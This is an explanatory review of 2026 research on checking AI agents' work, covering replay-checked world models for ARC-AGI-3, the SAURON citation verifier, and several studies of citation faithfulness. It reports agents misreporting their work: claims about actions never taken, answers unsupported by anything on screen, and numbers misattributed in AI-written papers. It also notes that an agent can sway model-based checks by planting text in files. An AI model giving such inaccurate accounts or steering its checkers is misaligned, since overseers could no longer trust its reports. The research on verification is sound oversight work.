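An agent cannot choose only the convenient entries in its history if its account has to reproduce all of them. Sergey Rodionov applied this idea to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid and has to work out what each action does and how to win. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes the original version of the system, in which a coding agent writes its theory of the game as a Python program that takes the state of the game and an action and computes what happens next.

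A second program checks the theory against the record. It starts from the opening position of each recorded attempt, feeds in the actions the agent took, and compares every predicted screen with the recorded one. In the later version of the agent, all 4,096 cells must match until the attempt ends, and the game's status must match at every step. A mismatch shows where the theory is wrong. The agent may override the drawing of a detail it can't yet explain, but the checker reports each override as a warning.

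For the refund, a comparable program would have to predict the payment system's replies. If it predicted that every request on a refundable fare succeeds, entry 7 would contradict it, and the agent could not fix this by leaving the entry out. Payment systems are much harder to predict than these games, where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of the agent on 25 public games. The first version keeps its theory as text but can still write code for its own use. The second must also maintain a program. The third adds regular prompts to simplify that program, and the fourth adds replay checking. The score depends on how many levels an agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time.

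| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

The version with replay checking scored highest in all four settings, beating the version with simplification alone by 0.6 to 8.6 points, but it used 16 to 49 percent more computation, measured in tokens weighted by price. The gain can't be credited to replay alone, because this version also received a fixed program structure, templates, and tools for diagnosing mismatches. Each version played each game only once, so the smallest differences may be chance. Writing the theory as a program did not help by itself, since the plain program scored below text in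 three of the four settings.

A stronger model could finish the games without the check but still scored higher with it. In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at extra high effort, the replay version completed all 183 levels and scored 98.97, while the text version left five levels unsolved and scored 92.34. At maximum effort, both versions completed every level. The text version scored 95.97 and the replay version 98.77, with more than three times the compute. The games were all public before the model's release, so its training data may have included them.

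### Why a perfect replay does not prove the rule

Suppose that a key has opened every door in the record and that all the doors were red. One program contains the rule that keys open doors, and another the rule that keys open red doors. Both reproduce the record exactly, and their predictions differ only when the agent reaches a blue door. For any program that fits a finite record, someone can write another that fits equally well but predicts a different result for an untried move. At the extreme, a program could store every past move with its result and look up the answers.

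*Twin* (2026), another agent for ARC-AGI-3, has to pass a replay of its full record before it takes a scored action. Its programs reproduced 99.4 percent of 11,314 recorded moves across the 25 games. In one game, the program replayed its own run almost perfectly but failed on moves the agent had never made. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), language models saw only recorded moves from a simulated world and had to write a program for its rules. The program that best fitted the record reproduced about 90 percent of it but predicted only 33 percent of the test moves correctly. A program written from a text of the rules got every test move right.

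In a deterministic game, the correct program always passes replay, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is 1 divided by the share of wrong programs that pass. That share would be tiny if the agent had written its program before making the recorded moves, but the agent revised the program against those same moves until it passed. If half of all wrong programs can be revised to pass in this way, the ratio is only 2.

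A prediction made before the result exists is a better test, because nobody can have fitted the program to that result. Rodionov's original agent had a tool for this that ran a plan in the program and the real game together and stopped when the two diverged. In the comparison of four versions, the tool was still among the agent's files, but the prompts never mentioned it.

It also matters where the program is accurate. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) measures this with a simple difference:

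gap = agree(D_gate) − agree(D_cwm)

Here agree(D) is the share of states in a set D for which the program matches the real game. D_gate is the set of states from random play on which the program passed its check, and D_cwm is the set of states it reaches when it plans its own moves. A program can do well on the first set and badly on the second, because its plans may lead to states that random play seldom reaches. Greater accuracy on the record also doesn't always improve play. In *Tycho* (2026), where an agent also plays ARC-AGI-3, automatic repairs made the agent's programs much more accurate, but the agent did worse than when it decided when to request a repair.

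A theory that fits everything so far can also keep an agent from looking for a better one. In one game, Rodionov's replay-checked agent with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort scored 4.76, while the text version scored 90.56 and the simplified program scored 100. Rodionov attributes the low score to tunnel vision in that attempt, and proposes as one remedy that the agent choose actions that could prove its theory wrong. For example, an agent that has only opened red doors with its key would try the key on a blue door before making a plan that relies on it.

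## How is a cited claim checked, and how much does the check add?

A replay checker works because a program can compute what each move in a game should produce. Most of what an agent tells a user can't be tested this way. No program can compute why somebody overspent in February, for example, so a checker has to look up the cited entry and judge whether it supports the claim. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* describes SAURON, a system that does this with ordinary code and model calls. Researchers at Scale AI and the University of Arizona published the paper in October 2026. SAURON is a separate verifier that starts after the agent has finished, so its results show how well one system can check another's work, and an agent checking itself might do worse.

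### From a claim to a receipt

SAURON receives the user's request, the agent's final message, the interaction record, the final state with any files, and a list of criteria for the task. In the researchers' running example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on saving for a house. After 51 recorded events, the agent replies only that it has updated the report. One of the task's thirty criteria requires the stored savings goal to be $20,000. Another requires the Amazon total in the report to match the account data that the agent retrieved, and a third requires the agent to have consulted the Chase account before reporting that total. Checking the savings goal requires only the final state, and checking the order of events requires only the record, but checking the Amazon total requires comparing the two.

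A small model first groups criteria that probably need the same evidence and writes a short guide to the run, which cannot count as evidence. A language model called the investigator then works through each group. Unlike SmartSnap's verifier, it can search the whole record, but it sees only the parts it requests, with at most 24,000 characters per reply. Advani found that confident messages tend to sway model judges, and the investigator's instructions address this weakness: "Never award a criterion solely because the agent claimed it was done."

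When the investigator finds something relevant, it submits what the researchers call an evidence atom:

a = (x, t, ℓ)

Here x is the claim in words, t is the type of evidence, and ℓ is the locator, the address of the source. For the savings goal, the claim is that the stored goal is $20,000, the type is a match with a stored value, and the locator is the path "budget.house_fund.goal". SAURON has twelve types, and each one determines what the locator must contain. A claim about the order of two events must cite exactly two different events, and a claim that the record disagrees with the final state must cite both the record and the state.

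The software then follows the locator and fetches the original source. If there is nothing to fetch, it rejects the claim and returns the reason to the investigator. In the example, a claim that the agent emailed the report fails here. This is the existence check, and it also means the next step uses the source itself, not the investigator's recollection of it.

SAURON uses ordinary code to check whether the record supports an exact claim. The code can compare a stored value with the claimed one, or confirm that one event came before another. If the claim is that the agent never called a certain tool, the code goes through every recorded call, because a search that found nothing may have missed one. The check is looser for free text, where the code accepts the expected words anywhere in the stored value, so "refunded" would match a note that reads "not refunded".

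A separate model call, the faithfulness checker, handles claims that need interpretation, such as the claim that the report attributes February's overspending to one-off Amazon purchases. The checker receives the claim and the cited source, without the investigator's reasoning, and decides whether that source alone fully supports the claim. It may accept a paraphrase but not an added fact or cause. In the refund case, it should reject entry 6 as proof that the customer got the money back. Withholding the investigator's reasoning keeps it from influencing the checker, but both calls run on the same model, so they may still make the same mistakes.

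Once the investigator has enough verified claims, it proposes a verdict of met or unmet for a criterion. A component called the finalizer drops any claim that failed its check, then decides whether the rest support the verdict. The remaining claims can all be true and still not be enough to support it. For example, if the agent had to cancel every subscription and there were five, three verified cancellations don't show that the criterion was met. For the Amazon total, the verified claims show $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data, so the criterion is unmet.

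SAURON saves each verdict with a receipt, which lists the verified claims behind it and their locators. A person who doubts the verdict on the Amazon total can open two sources and compare two numbers. If the investigator runs out of budget, SAURON counts the undecided criteria as unmet but marks them as missing evidence, so a reader can distinguish them from proven failures.

### Results against other verifiers

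The main test used 100 runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked as a personal assistant in a simulated environment. Two people judged each of the 2,586 criteria with access to everything, and agreed on 95 percent before a senior annotator settled the rest. About 30 percent of the criteria were unmet. The researchers scored verifiers by F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP counts the unmet criteria the verifier correctly reports, FP the met criteria it wrongly fails, and FN the unmet criteria it wrongly passes. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SAURON scored 0.96. The next-best verifier, Gandalf, scored 0.92. It uses tools to inspect the final state but normally doesn't receive the record. Autorubric, which reads only the request and the agent's final message, scored 0.65.

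SAURON wrongly passed 21 criteria and wrongly failed 44, while Gandalf wrongly passed 43 and wrongly failed 78. These counts give a pass a likelihood ratio of about 36 for SAURON and 17 for Gandalf. Both ratios are high, but they apply to a single criterion. Each task had 26 criteria on average, so even SAURON made 65 errors in 100 runs, or about two for every three tasks.

SAURON also cost less than Gandalf, at $298 for the whole test against $388. The choice of model affected the cost much more. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, SAURON scored 0.91 and cost $7.80 in total.

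In a second test, the researchers planted faults in recorded runs and paired each faulty run with its clean version. The 637 pairs covered 13 kinds of fault, such as a deleted tool call or a claim about an action the agent never took. SAURON detected 97 percent of the faults and raised false alarms on 2 percent of the clean runs. Because many of the faults were visible only in the record, the researchers also gave the full record to Gandalf and Autorubric. With it, Gandalf detected 74 percent of the faults with a false alarm rate of 7 percent, and Autorubric detected 84 percent with a rate of 13 percent.

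The gaps were widest where the record and the final state disagreed. In one kind of fault, the researchers changed a stored value but not the agent's report of it. The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate was 0.90 for SAURON and −0.27 for Gandalf with the record, so Gandalf flagged clean runs at a higher rate than faulty ones. In another kind, a tool reported saving a value that was missing from the final state, and the scores were 1.00 for SAURON and −0.10 for Gandalf.

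Autorubric also did badly on these faults, but it cannot inspect the final state, which it needed to compare with the record. Gandalf had access to both, so its failure is better evidence that a verifier can have all the information and still miss a contradiction. It is less clear that SAURON succeeded because it checks citations. SAURON's investigator is instructed to look for disagreements between record and state, and one of SAURON's twelve evidence types is for reporting them. Gandalf kept its standard instructions, and telling it to make the comparison might have closed some of the gap.

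SAURON's designers also planted the faults, although they had fixed its prompts beforehand. TRAIL, a benchmark of 148 recorded runs in which people had marked 841 real errors, was a harder test, with no final state to inspect. On general research tasks, SAURON located 73 percent of the errors on average and identified both the place and the kind of error for 44 percent. On coding tasks, it located 43 percent and identified both for 10 percent. The rivals did worse, identifying both for at most 6 percent of the coding errors, but SAURON's results were still far below its 97 percent on planted faults.

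### How much the claim check adds

The researchers then removed parts of SAURON one at a time and measured the effect on 860 decisions, again with GPT-5.6 Sol. Small changes in F1 are hard to interpret when the score is already high, so the table also gives errors per 100 failures caught, calculated from (FP + FN) / TP = 2(1/F1 − 1).

| Version of SAURON | F1 | Errors per 100 failures caught | Relative cost |
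|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.96 | 8 | 1.00 |
| No access to the record | 0.81 | 47 | 1.00 |
| No claim checks | 0.93 | 15 | 0.60 |
| No faithfulness checker | 0.93 | 15 | 0.66 |
| No mechanical checks | 0.96 | 8 | 1.01 |
| Full record supplied at the start | 0.97 | 6 | 3.03 |

Removing access to the record lowered F1 by 0.15, while removing the claim checks lowered it by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40 percent. On these figures, anyone building a verifier should make sure it can read the record before adding claim checks.

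The test set probably exaggerates the difference, however. Of the 860 decisions, 354 came from the planted-fault runs, where the record often contained the only sign of trouble. In the main test, only 16 percent of the criteria concerned how the agent had worked, and Gandalf reached 0.92 without seeing the record. For ordinary work, losing the record would probably lower the score by less than 0.15.

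The 0.03 figure may also understate the value of the claim checks. Without them, errors roughly double, from 8 to 15 per 100 failures caught. The main test cost about $3 per run, so if dropping the checks also saved 40 percent there, they would cost about $1.20 per run. That is a small cost when the agent is refunding $686, but perhaps not when it is answering a routine baggage question.

The 0.03 is also a measure of the support check alone, not of citation as a whole. In the version without claim checks, the investigator still had to cite a source for every claim, the software still fetched each source and rejected locators that led nowhere, and the finalizer still judged whether the claims justified the verdict. That version lacked only the test of whether a source supported its claim. No version dropped citations, so the experiment doesn't show how much they contribute. Having to find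 a source before making a claim may prevent many errors that the support check would otherwise have to catch.

GPT-5.6 Sol may also make few unsupported claims to begin with. A weaker investigator could benefit more from the check, but its checker, running on the same model, would be weaker too. The researchers ran these comparisons only with Sol.

The mechanical checks made no measurable difference because exact claims were rare and the faithfulness checker handled them well. However, the researchers acknowledge that an agent can sway a model-based check by writing text into a file or its record. Such text can't sway a comparison of two numbers, which is still a reason to keep the mechanical checks.

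### What the verifier and the humans disagreed about

The researchers reviewed all 65 cases in the main test where SAURON's verdict differed from the human one. In 62 of them, SAURON and the human agreed on what the evidence showed but interpreted the criterion differently.

When SAURON and the annotators disagreed, SAURON was usually stricter. One criterion required the report to give the next Amazon Prime billing date as May 22, 2026. The agent had written "next billing May 22", which SAURON failed because the year was missing and the annotators passed. SAURON was more lenient in six cases. For example, it accepted separate debt payments of $1,470 and $570 where a criterion required the report to state a total of $2,040.

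In two of the remaining three cases, SAURON ran out of budget. In the third, it accepted a milestone labeled "LLC filed" in a planning tool as evidence of a company filing, but the annotators considered the claim unsupported. Only the third case looks like a failure of the support check, so a perfect check would have removed very few of the 65 errors. Clearer criteria might have removed most of them.

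This is a problem in everyday use because people don't attach 26 written criteria to a request. A customer who asks for a refund may consider the task done when the airline sends the money, or only when the money arrives. Even if every citation is accurate, the agent's record could show success under one reading and failure under the other.

### Claims that go beyond the screen

SAURON's support check applies to claims that its own investigator writes. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead checked the claims in agents' answers. It gave browser-operating agents 220 tasks on real English and Korean websites. For each task, people listed what an agent would have to see on screen to justify an answer, without requiring a particular page or route. A judge model then decided whether the answer appeared to complete the task, whether the agent had seen the required information, and whether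 that information supported the answer's main claims.

Google's Gemini agent appeared to succeed in 83.2 percent of tasks but passed all three tests in only 48.6 percent. In 12.7 percent of tasks, its answer looked successful although the required information had never appeared on its screen. In another 21.8 percent, the information had appeared, but the agent's claims went beyond it. Three people reviewed 27 runs classed as missing the required information, and all three found that required evidence was missing in 25 of them.

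One agent had to find out what the health website WebMD says about burnout. It answered that WebMD recognizes burnout as a real medical condition. The page it had reached was a list of search results with titles such as "Diabetes Burnout", and it didn't contain that statement. The statement presumably came from the model's training.

An unsupported answer can still be correct, so these figures are not error rates. Nam and colleagues note that their standard may penalize reasonable common-sense inferences. But many of the tasks were about prices, opening times or availability, which a model can't learn from training. A user who reads only the answer can't tell which details the agent looked up.

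The judge agreed with people in 89 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the length of the run, when it first turned the screenshots into a written list of evidence and then compared the claims with that list. When it worked directly from the screenshots, it agreed with people in 58 to 72 percent of cases. SAURON similarly separates finding evidence from deciding what it proves. However, the written list can leave things out. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the list omitted the visual details, so the judge could not confirm them.

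### When the record lacks the evidence

A judge that works only from screenshots cannot confirm anything the agent never displayed. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) built VAGEN, a verifier that can also inspect the computer directly, but tries sources that take less effort first. It starts with the final screenshot and a list of the agent's operations, from which a model has removed the agent's plans and intentions. If these aren't enough to decide, VAGEN opens earlier screenshots. As a last resort, it runs commands or clicks through the interface.

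On 361 desktop tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both agent and verifier, VAGEN's verdict matched the human verdict 92.9 percent of the time. The best alternative, ProRe, matched it 87.3 percent of the time. ProRe also probes the computer, but the model that decides what to probe can't open the record. The published precision and recall imply that a pass verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 8 for VAGEN and 5 for ProRe. These ratios are for whole tasks, so they can't be compared with SAURON's, which is for single criteria.

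Cui and colleagues then removed VAGEN's tools. Its accuracy fell from 83.1 to 78.5 percent when it couldn't act on the computer, and to 80.5 percent when it couldn't open earlier screenshots. These figures are lower than those in the human comparison because they use the benchmark's test scripts, which wrongly fail some successful runs. Inspecting the computer therefore improved accuracy somewhat more than looking back through the screenshots did on these desktop tasks. SAURON's experiments can't show whether the same is true for office work, because every version of SAURON had access to the final state.

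A verifier that acts on the computer can destroy the evidence or complete the task itself if it clicks the wrong button. When Cui and colleagues ran several checks on the same machine, they restricted the verifier to read-only actions.

### Finding entries in a long record

A verifier that chooses which entries to open may overlook a relevant one. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tried to reduce this risk by organizing the record before a model reads it. Their Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph links each request to the actions that followed and to the agent's response, and every item points back to its original entry. Ordinary code builds the graph, so no model can misread the record at this step.

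One test used 100 real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to something the agent did. The monitoring model received each session only up to the objection. It had to identify the decision that needed the user's attention and cite the evidence. With the graph, Claude Sonnet 5 cited at least one correct entry in 60 percent of sessions, compared with 48 percent when it read the original record. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 55 to 61 percent.

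Helping a model find the right code did not always help it explain that code. In another test, the researchers changed five behaviors in a software project without breaking its existing tests. The graph raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the altered code from 0.464 to 0.671, but its score for explaining the changes stayed at 0.598. A monitor like this could cite the correct lines and still misdescribe them, an error that a support check is meant to catch.

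Organizing the record doesn't help if the software has already hidden the relevant entries. Sheshanarayana and Goli, who found that hiding steps could spoil 31 percent of correct verdicts, also tested ways to repair them, using two models on two benchmarks. Asking the same question again, with the steps still hidden, repaired 23 to 33 percent of the failures, so some of the damage came from unstable verdicts rather than missing evidence. Restoring the order and names of the hidden actions repaired 34 to 54 percent. Restoring the exact entries repaired 74 to 83 percent, so a log of which tools an agent called is a poor substitute for a record of what they returned.

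Verifiers that must identify their evidence first are more cautious, but they leave more cases undecided, which somebody would then have to settle. When several steps were combined into one, these verifiers turned 10.6 percent of their correct verdicts into wrong ones and gave no verdict in another 24 percent of cases. For verifiers that judged directly, the figures were 15.8 and 0.7 percent.

These results don't show what happens when software summarizes an agent's history, as Anthropic's SDK does in long sessions. In the condition that removed earlier history, Sheshanarayana and Goli replaced it with a marker rather than a summary. A summary might preserve the fact a verifier needs, or wrongly report that a rejected refund had gone through.

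### Evidence pages for human reviewers

Receipts and evidence lists are also meant to save people time. HANSEL, the system Zhang and colleagues built for checking web agents, uses a model to select the pages an answer depends on. It then opens those pages live, with the agent's searches and filters restored and the relevant parts highlighted. If the agent looked for apartments in the wrong city, the user can see the mistake in the search box and correct it there.

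On 96 recorded tasks, 80.2 percent of the pages HANSEL selected were also marked as evidence by human annotators, and HANSEL found 86.3 percent of the pages they had marked. The annotators judged 86 of HANSEL's 532 highlights invalid, in some cases because the model had treated its own reasoning as text on the page. SAURON's retrieval step is meant to reject that kind of evidence.

Fourteen people then used HANSEL and an ordinary interface with source links to check eight answers, half of them wrong. Both interfaces also showed the agent's steps. In the trials they got right, people took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it, and they reported less effort with HANSEL. They submitted the correct answer in 46 of 56 trials with HANSEL and in 42 of 56 without it. The time saving is convincing, but the difference of four correct answers could easily be due to chance.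 People still got 10 trials wrong with HANSEL, even with the relevant pages open.

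## Can the cited evidence be real and the answer still wrong?

An agent can cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. It can also collect sources that contain the right answer and still draw the wrong conclusion. Recent studies have measured both failures, as well as correct answers with worthless citations.

### Real papers that don't support the claim

In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave agents unsolved biomedical research questions and ten tools for searching papers, trial registries and databases. The agents ran on GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, three models with publicly available weights. The questions have no settled answers, so an agent could not do well just by repeating a source from an answer key. Only about 35 of the agents' 4,863 citations (0.7 percent) led to no record.

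A GLM-5.1 judge then compared each claim with the title and abstract of the cited record. Of 4,649 real citations, 37.4 percent supported the claim, 46.7 percent partly supported it and 15.9 percent did not support it. In one case, a model wrote that a vaccine had remained about 91 percent effective against symptomatic COVID-19, but cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right and the model named the correct trial in its text, but it gave the wrong identifier.

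The 15.9 percent figure depends heavily on the judge. Claude Opus 4.7 put the rate at 10.6 percent, although it ranked the three models in the same order. On 118 citations that both Opus and GLM judged, their agreement on whether a citation failed had a Cohen's kappa of 0.755. They agreed much less with a reader without medical expertise, who checked 50 citations that Jeong had chosen to include many suspected failures and disagreements. The reader rejected 6, Opus 11 and GLM 18. Kappa was 0.51 between the reader and Opus, and 0.29 between the reader and GLM.

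Each model rejected five of the six papers the reader rejected, so the clearest mismatches are not in doubt. Only experts could settle whether the models were too strict in their other rejections or the reader accepted papers on the right topic that did not establish the claim.

A judge can also be too lenient with subtle mismatches. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a verifier with a threshold set to catch 90 percent of easy mismatches. At that threshold, it caught only 37 percent of the harder mismatches that people had labeled.

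Checking whether a source exists is much easier. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses cited by ten models and research agents, mostly from 2025. Between 3 and 13 percent were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, so they had probably never existed. When the researchers gave three models a tool for checking links, dead links fell below 1 percent in all three.

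A citation can link to a real, relevant page that doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examined web research reports by 14 models, including 11 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For those 11, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims. Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, which let the models search more, lowered support from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. These support rates may be too low, because the software treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the source may not have been meant to support.

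### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

The same problem arises when an agent reports on its own work. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied research papers written by AI agents that had also run the experiments. They checked 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand against the files the agents had produced. About four in five of the numbers without proper support did appear in those files, but they belonged to a different experiment, metric or run.

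One paper reported a result of 0.1000 for one of its models. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match was a configuration setting. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files would accept it. Such a program accepted 87 to 95 percent of the misattributed numbers. Even if it also accepted every properly sourced number, a match would be at most 1.15 times as likely for a properly sourced number as for a misattributed one.

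Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. The program repeats the comparison with ten slightly altered numbers, and certifies the original only if its context matches well and better than the context of any altered number. Human readers confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. However, it certified only 23 percent of the claims, and more than half of the rest were also properly sourced, so failing this check is not good evidence that a number is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, found more of the properly sourced numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

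A certified number may still come from a badly designed experiment. An answer can also be correct when its citation is irrelevant. In *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), an agent had to decide whether the literature supported a claim about how a protein becomes active in dying neurons. It cited a sentence about how cells sense the size of microbes, which is no evidence either way, but its verdict of "support" matched the benchmark's label. Rejecting every answer with a bad citation would therefore discard some correct answers.

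### Where research systems lose their citations

Many systems that write long research reports divide the work among several agents. Searchers summarize web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report from the notes. A claim can lose its citation at any of these steps, or an agent can add something that no source contains.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines where this happens by comparing each agent's sentences with the text that agent received. It checks for four mistakes: making a claim the input does not support, relying on input that has no citation, leaving out the citation, and including only some of the citations the claim needs.

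In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, only 3.8 percent of the passages that searchers copied from single pages were missing necessary context. Errors were more common in the researchers' notes, which combine several pages (70.8 percent), and in the orchestrator's sentences (30.9 percent). Even so, Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7 percent of the errors in the final reports to the orchestrator. About 30 percent of its errors were claims that its input did not support. In the rest, the input contained the information, but the report's citations were missing or incomplete. A reader who finds a claim without adequate citations can't tell which of these happened.

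The tracing method probably misses some earlier errors because it works backward from the report and stops at the first agent that made a mistake. If a researcher invented a figure and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method would attribute the error only to the orchestrator. The method's labels also matched the human labels on just 76 percent of 50 sentences.

TrajectoryKit, which runs every agent on the same small model, had a more serious problem. About 95 percent of the errors in its reports were unsupported claims, often precise statistics attributed to sources that did not contain them.

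Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q. In one, they instructed the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. In the other, they replaced the researcher agents' notes with the original passages from the pages they cited. Each change raised the share of claims with supporting citations from about 64.5 percent to about 70 percent. The standard errors were three to four points, so the true gains could be considerably smaller or larger. The second change is more interesting because it gives the orchestrator the source text instead of another agent's interpretation of it.

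### Answering again from the stored evidence

A single agent can also misinterpret what it reads and rely on that mistake in later steps. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026) describes a method, EIR, that keeps what the agent read but discards what it concluded. The agent starts with a question and the titles of ten or twenty paragraphs. At each turn it chooses a paragraph to read, and the software copies each of its sentences into an evidence store, with the paragraph's title and the sentence's position.

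The agent also maintains a list of the information it still needs and a list of its conclusions so far. Each conclusion cites sentences in the store. On the next turn, the agent receives both lists and the latest paragraph, but not the text of earlier paragraphs. As in SmartSnap, the agent can cite stored evidence but cannot create or alter it. The software rejects any citation to a sentence the agent has not read. It doesn't check whether a cited sentence supports the conclusion, so a wrong conclusion can remain on the list with a valid citation.

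The agent can read up to six paragraphs before it has to finish. The software then sets aside both lists and any answer the agent has proposed, and makes a new call to the same model:

(ŷ, F̂) = f(q, E)

Here q is the question, E is the set of stored sentences, ŷ is the answer, and F̂ is the list of sentences cited for it. The earlier reasoning can affect this answer only through which paragraphs the agent chose.

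Diehl and Lim illustrate the method with the question "Who is Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham's aunt?" According to the available paragraphs, Humphrey's mother was Eleanor de Bohun, and Eleanor had a sister, Mary de Bohun, so Mary is his aunt. Diehl and Lim tested the question on two methods that try to correct an agent's reasoning, both using GPT-4.1 Mini. Both methods found these facts but answered wrongly.

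The first method, Agentic SSR, divides the reasoning behind each proposed action into three parts and has the model judge each part three times. After reading about Eleanor and Mary, the agent then investigated the relatives of Humphrey's father and other branches of the family. On the last turn, the model rejected the agent's statement of the facts in all three judgments, but the judgments did not agree on a correction. The agent answered "Lady Anne Neville" after 66 model calls. Reflexion repeats the whole search with written feedback from the previous attempt. It used 22 calls over five attempts and named Eleanor, Humphrey's mother, every time.

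In a separate eight-call run recorded as an illustration, the EIR agent also reached a wrong answer while reading. The new call, which saw only the question and the stored sentences, answered "Mary de Bohun". If the other two agents had cited the sentences about Eleanor and Mary, an existence check would not have caught their mistakes, because they had read both. A support check could have caught Reflexion's answer, since the record identified Eleanor as Humphrey's mother.

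### How much the new call helps

Diehl and Lim tested the methods on 1,000 questions from each of three sets, all of which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The scores below are answer F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer, from 0 to 100. This is different from the F1 used earlier to score verifiers. The baseline agent reads paragraphs and gives its answer without a separate final call.

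| Model and question set | Baseline | Agentic SSR | Reflexion, up to five attempts | EIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | 64.4 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 72.6 |
| Haiku 4.5, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 49.7 | 41.1 | 66.0 | 70.2 |
| Haiku 4.5, MuSiQue | 40.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, HotpotQA | 56.2 | 59.5 | 65.1 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 42.1 | 48.2 | 59.0 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, MuSiQue | 34.4 | 34.8 | 42.8 | 57.5 |
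| Average model calls per question | 3.24 | 35.29 | 12.41 | 4.85 |

EIR beat the baseline by 8.3 to 32.8 points and used far fewer calls than either correction method. For Reflexion, a separate program compared each attempt with the reference answer and stopped when they matched, which is help no real user could provide. EIR still scored higher in all six settings, though its lead with Haiku 4.5 on MuSiQue could be chance.

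Some of EIR's gain over the baseline came from differences in formatting. With Haiku 4.5 on MuSiQue, about a fifth of the baseline's outputs couldn't be read as answers. When Diehl and Lim compared only the questions where both methods gave readable answers, EIR's lead there fell from 11.2 to 3.8 points. Its other five leads were still between 6.8 and 30.7 points.

It is less clear that discarding the old reasoning caused the improvement. To test that, Diehl and Lim would have needed a final call that received both the stored sentences and the old lists, which they did not run. Their closest comparison used a harder version of HotpotQA, in which agents had to search 5.2 million Wikipedia paragraphs. They compared the answer the agent proposed while searching with the answer from the new call. In the runs where the agent had proposed an answer, the score rose from 43.6 to 64.8 with GPT-4.1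 Mini and from 55.0 to 61.9 with Haiku 4.5.

But besides the old reasoning, the two calls also differed in how much text they had available. The searching agent had only its lists and the latest text, while the new call could read everything in the store at once. Seeing the full evidence again might explain the whole gain, though some of it may just reflect better-worded answers. In another test, a single call that received all ten or twenty paragraphs without searching first scored within about 3 points of EIR on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and about 6 points lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Most of EIR's advantage over the baseline therefore seems to come from answering in one call with all the relevant text available.

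### Better citations without better answers

Diehl and Lim also scored how closely the cited sentences matched those the benchmarks' annotators had marked as necessary. EIR beat the baseline on both citations and answers in all six settings, but the method with better answers did not always have better citations. With GPT-4.1 Mini on 2WikiMultiHopQA, EIR scored 15.9 points higher than Reflexion on answers but 2.3 points lower on citations. The single call with all the paragraphs had better citation scores than EIR in every setting, including the two where its answers were clearly worse.

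Having all the evidence was often not enough either. Of EIR's 6,000 answers, 2,758 did not exactly match the reference. In 1,510 of these, more than half, the agent had read every paragraph that the annotators considered necessary. Some of these answers were correct but worded differently, so there were fewer real mistakes. In the other 1,248 cases, Diehl and Lim added the missing paragraphs and repeated the final call, which produced an exact match only 27 percent of the time.

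### When the wrong answer stays in view

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested more directly whether an earlier mistake interferes with reading the evidence. They asked four models with publicly available weights to answer hard research questions from memory. When a model answered wrongly, they inserted its answer into a new conversation and supplied passages that contained the correct one. The table shows, in percentage points, how accuracy changed compared with giving the model the same passages without its earlier answer.

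| Model | Model had stated the wrong answer confidently | User insisted on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 4 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −16.1 | −32.9 |

Three of the four models almost always dropped their own wrong answer when they could see the evidence. If this holds for longer records, hiding the earlier reasoning should help a model like Nemotron far more than the others. But the test used only a one-line answer, and several pages of mistaken reasoning might be harder to discard. The test also didn't include the two models that Diehl and Lim used.

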